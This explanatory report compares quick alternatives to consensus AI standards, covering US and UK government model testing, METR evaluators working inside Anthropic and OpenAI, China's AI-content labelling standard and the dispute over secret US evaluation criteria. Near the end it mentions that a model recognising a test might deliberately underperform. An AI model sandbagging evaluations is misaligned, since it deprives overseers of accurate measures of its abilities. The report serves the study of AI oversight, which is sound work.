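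CAISI used to publish some of its results, but in June 2026 the Trump administration reportedly told it to stop (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). It has no permanent director, and its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

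The US administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Critics told the Associated Press that the government might alter or play down CAISI's findings to suit the industry. Others thought that being nearer the president could bring CAISI more money.

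The UK AI Security Institute works more openly. The government announced it in November 2023, and the institute published its first test results, on five unnamed models, in May 2024. The tests covered the models' knowledge of chemistry and biology, their ability to hack and to act as agents, and how easily users could get around their safeguards. The institute also released its testing software, Inspect, so that anyone could run similar tests and developers could suggest improvements.

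The institute can add a new test whenever it has written one. But it relies on developers to give it access voluntarily, has no power to stop a release, and does not decide what test result would justify stopping one. In November 2024 the British and American institutes published a joint evaluation of an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, four weeks after the model was released.

Direct testing also carries risks that a written standard doesn't, as in the institute's test of Claude Mythos 5 on the live internet.

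### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company and compared them to the officials who supervise banks from within. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a team from METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons, access similar to an employee's. The update also named SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and Accenture, a consulting firm, as evaluators.

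Anthropic has given six METR employees workspace, company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR publishes its own conclusions, and Anthropic can't veto them, though it can require METR to remove certain sensitive findings. Anthropic says it can't publish everything itself because some information would help attackers or competitors.

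OpenAI announced similar agreements in mid-November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study or test AI models. The four groups publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had already given METR, an outside organization, access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), a pilot that ended in March 2026. The access included the models' raw reasoning, the text they produce while working out an answer. A government that tests only models about to be released would see neither these internal models nor their reasoning.

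In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research much faster, though less than twice as fast. A private version of its report was more hesitant and called it plausible that the overall speed-up was more than twofold. METR, which had read the private version, calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of its main indicators (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). Without METR's access, the public would have had only Anthropic's more reassuring statement.

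Critics doubt that this amounts to supervision. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and close social ties to people at AI companies, and that Anthropic can take away whatever authority it has. A bank, by contrast, can't dismiss its supervisor. METR deserves credit for disclosing the ties, but disclosure doesn't remove them.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) raises the problem that companies choose who assesses them, and proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators. For ISO/IEC 42001 certification, accreditation bodies already check the auditors, but the company still chooses and pays its auditor.

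### China's state-directed standards

China has used standards more than any other country to regulate generative AI, and the state decides when it needs them. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, published a draft rule on labelling AI-generated content on 14 September 2024. On the same day TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, published a draft of the accompanying technical standard.

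The public had until 13 November to comment. The government issued the standard, GB 45438-2025, on 28 February 2025. The standard and the rule both took effect on 1 September.

The standard requires a label that people can see or hear, such as a line of text, a spoken notice or a mark on an image. It also requires a machine-readable label in the file's metadata that identifies the company that provided the service. Online platforms must check the content users upload for these labels. Anyone can check a visible label, but content that is missing a required label is hard to spot, and a screenshot does not keep the metadata.

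#### Where China saves time

China's labelling standard took 352 days to go from public draft to legal effect, about as long as the 349 days EN 18286 took in Europe. But China's figure includes six months for companies to adapt. From public draft to final text, China took 167 days and CEN and CENELEC took 255.

The larger difference came earlier, in drafting. TC260 issued a short labelling guide in August 2023 and had a full draft 13 months later, whereas JTC 21 took 29 months from the Commission's request to agree on its draft. The comparison favours China, because a labelling format is much easier to standardise than a quality-management system covering a whole law.

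China also uses provisional texts that have practical force. In October 2023 TC260 published a draft on the security of generative AI services, and it finished the text in under five months. Providers could use it to prepare the security assessments that the CAC expects before a public launch. A national standard on the same subject, GB/T 45654-2025, followed in April 2025 and took effect that November, 20 months after the provisional text was finished. The EU has nothing equivalent for high-risk systems, because its lighter documents give no presumption of conformity.

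#### How consensus differs

For a vote to pass in a Chinese technical committee, three-quarters of its members must vote, two-thirds of those voting must approve, and no more than a quarter may vote against. On paper, the last two conditions are close to ISO's.

China's standards administration sets up the committees and appoints their members. For a mandatory standard such as the one on labelling, the responsible government department organises the drafting, and the state approves the result. Companies can comment and often help to write the text, but no outside body has a vote that could stop it, unlike at ISO and CEN, where national standards bodies do.

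The lack of independent committee members matters most when a standard covers political content. China's 2024 document on generative AI services lists 31 risks, and the first group concerns content that violates "core socialist values". A committee with independent members might have asked whether political criticism belongs in a security standard. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, notes that the Chinese government can veto both the AI products its citizens use and the content those products generate.

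### Speed and checking compared

The times in the table run from the public decision to the first use, so they leave out any earlier preparation. For China, they start from the publication of the draft.

| Substitute | Time to first use | Who can check the result | What is lost without open consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 3 months from signature | Attorney general, and readers of the published parts | A chance to object before a company loosens its limits |
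| New York's RAISE Act | Just over 12 months from signature | Attorney general and a new state office | The same, unless the office writes stricter rules |
| US pre-release testing | 2 months from order to framework, start date unpublished | The government and, in part, the companies tested | Knowing what counts as failing |
| UK AI Security Institute | 6 months from announcement to first results | Readers of its reports and users of its software | An agreed limit for stopping a release |
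| METR at Anthropic | About a month from promise to access | METR, and the public after redactions | Evaluators the company didn't choose |
| China's labelling standard | 12 months from draft | The regulator, platforms and, for visible labels, anyone | An independent vote against the text |

All six were quicker than EN 18286, but only China's labelling standard specifies exactly what a company's product must do. This is possible because a label doesn't depend on how capable the model is. None of the other five sets a measurable limit that is the same for different developers.

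### The dispute over secret criteria

In *The Many Open Questions*, written for the legal site Lawfare in October, Conner (2026) calls the American arrangement a de facto licensing system. The framework is unpublished, so it is unclear which models it covers, who may see it, and whether companies may still share models with foreign governments.

In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Conner argues that a series of steps together created a licence, though no single step did. The order of 2 June ruled out any mandatory licence. Ten days later, the export controls showed what the government could do to a company, and OpenAI then accepted a limited launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a wider one.

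The criticism comes from the right as well as from the progressive Center for American Progress. In June, before the framework was finished, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the programme an involuntary approval regime.

Secrecy makes informal licensing more likely because a company can't show that it has met a criterion it hasn't seen. It can only ask whether the government is satisfied, so it has a reason to keep officials happy in other ways. Just Security argues that courts would quickly block a formal permit scheme that had no basis in law. An informal request is harder to challenge, since a company that agrees to it has no decision to take to court.

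The evidence for this is still thin. Both restrictions ended within three weeks, and the government imposed them before the framework existed, when it had no procedure to follow. The finished procedure may be more predictable, and the administration could settle the question by publishing it.

#### Would published criteria last?

Supporters of secrecy can point out that developers can train on published test questions, and that a published list of dangerous hacking skills would tell attackers what to look for. Numerical thresholds also go out of date, as the 10^26 threshold has. De Mooy, who wants published criteria, concedes that a company can keep a training run just under such a threshold, or strengthen the model with further training that takes little computing power.

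Governments have long published criteria without publishing the tests that go with them. De Mooy's example is encryption. For decades, US export rules gave the key lengths above which a product needed review, while the government's methods for assessing products stayed classified.

The comparison is imperfect because a key length is a single number that anyone can read off, and no single number measures hacking ability. A published criterion could still describe an ability in words, such as breaking into a well-defended network without human help. Memorising answers would not help a model do that. A model that recognised the test might do worse on purpose, but keeping the criteria secret doesn't prevent that.

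Keeping only the questions secret also appears to be practical. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the US standards agency announced a platform in July 2026 that grades models on data available nowhere else. China's 2024 document published the size of the test and the pass mark. A provider needs at least 2,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers in a sample must be acceptable. The document lets the provider choose the questions and recommends updating them every month. The limits can therefore stay the same while the questions change, but a provider can also choose easy questions.

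Much of what De Mooy asks for concerns the review process rather than the tests. De Mooy argues that reviews should have a maximum length, and that the model should go ahead when the time runs out unless the government names a legal power to stop it. Developers should receive written reasons and be able to appeal to another authority. The government should tell the public each year how many models it reviewed and how long the reviews took. A developer can't game a deadline by training a model on it, and these rules would work as well for GPT-5.6 as for any later model.
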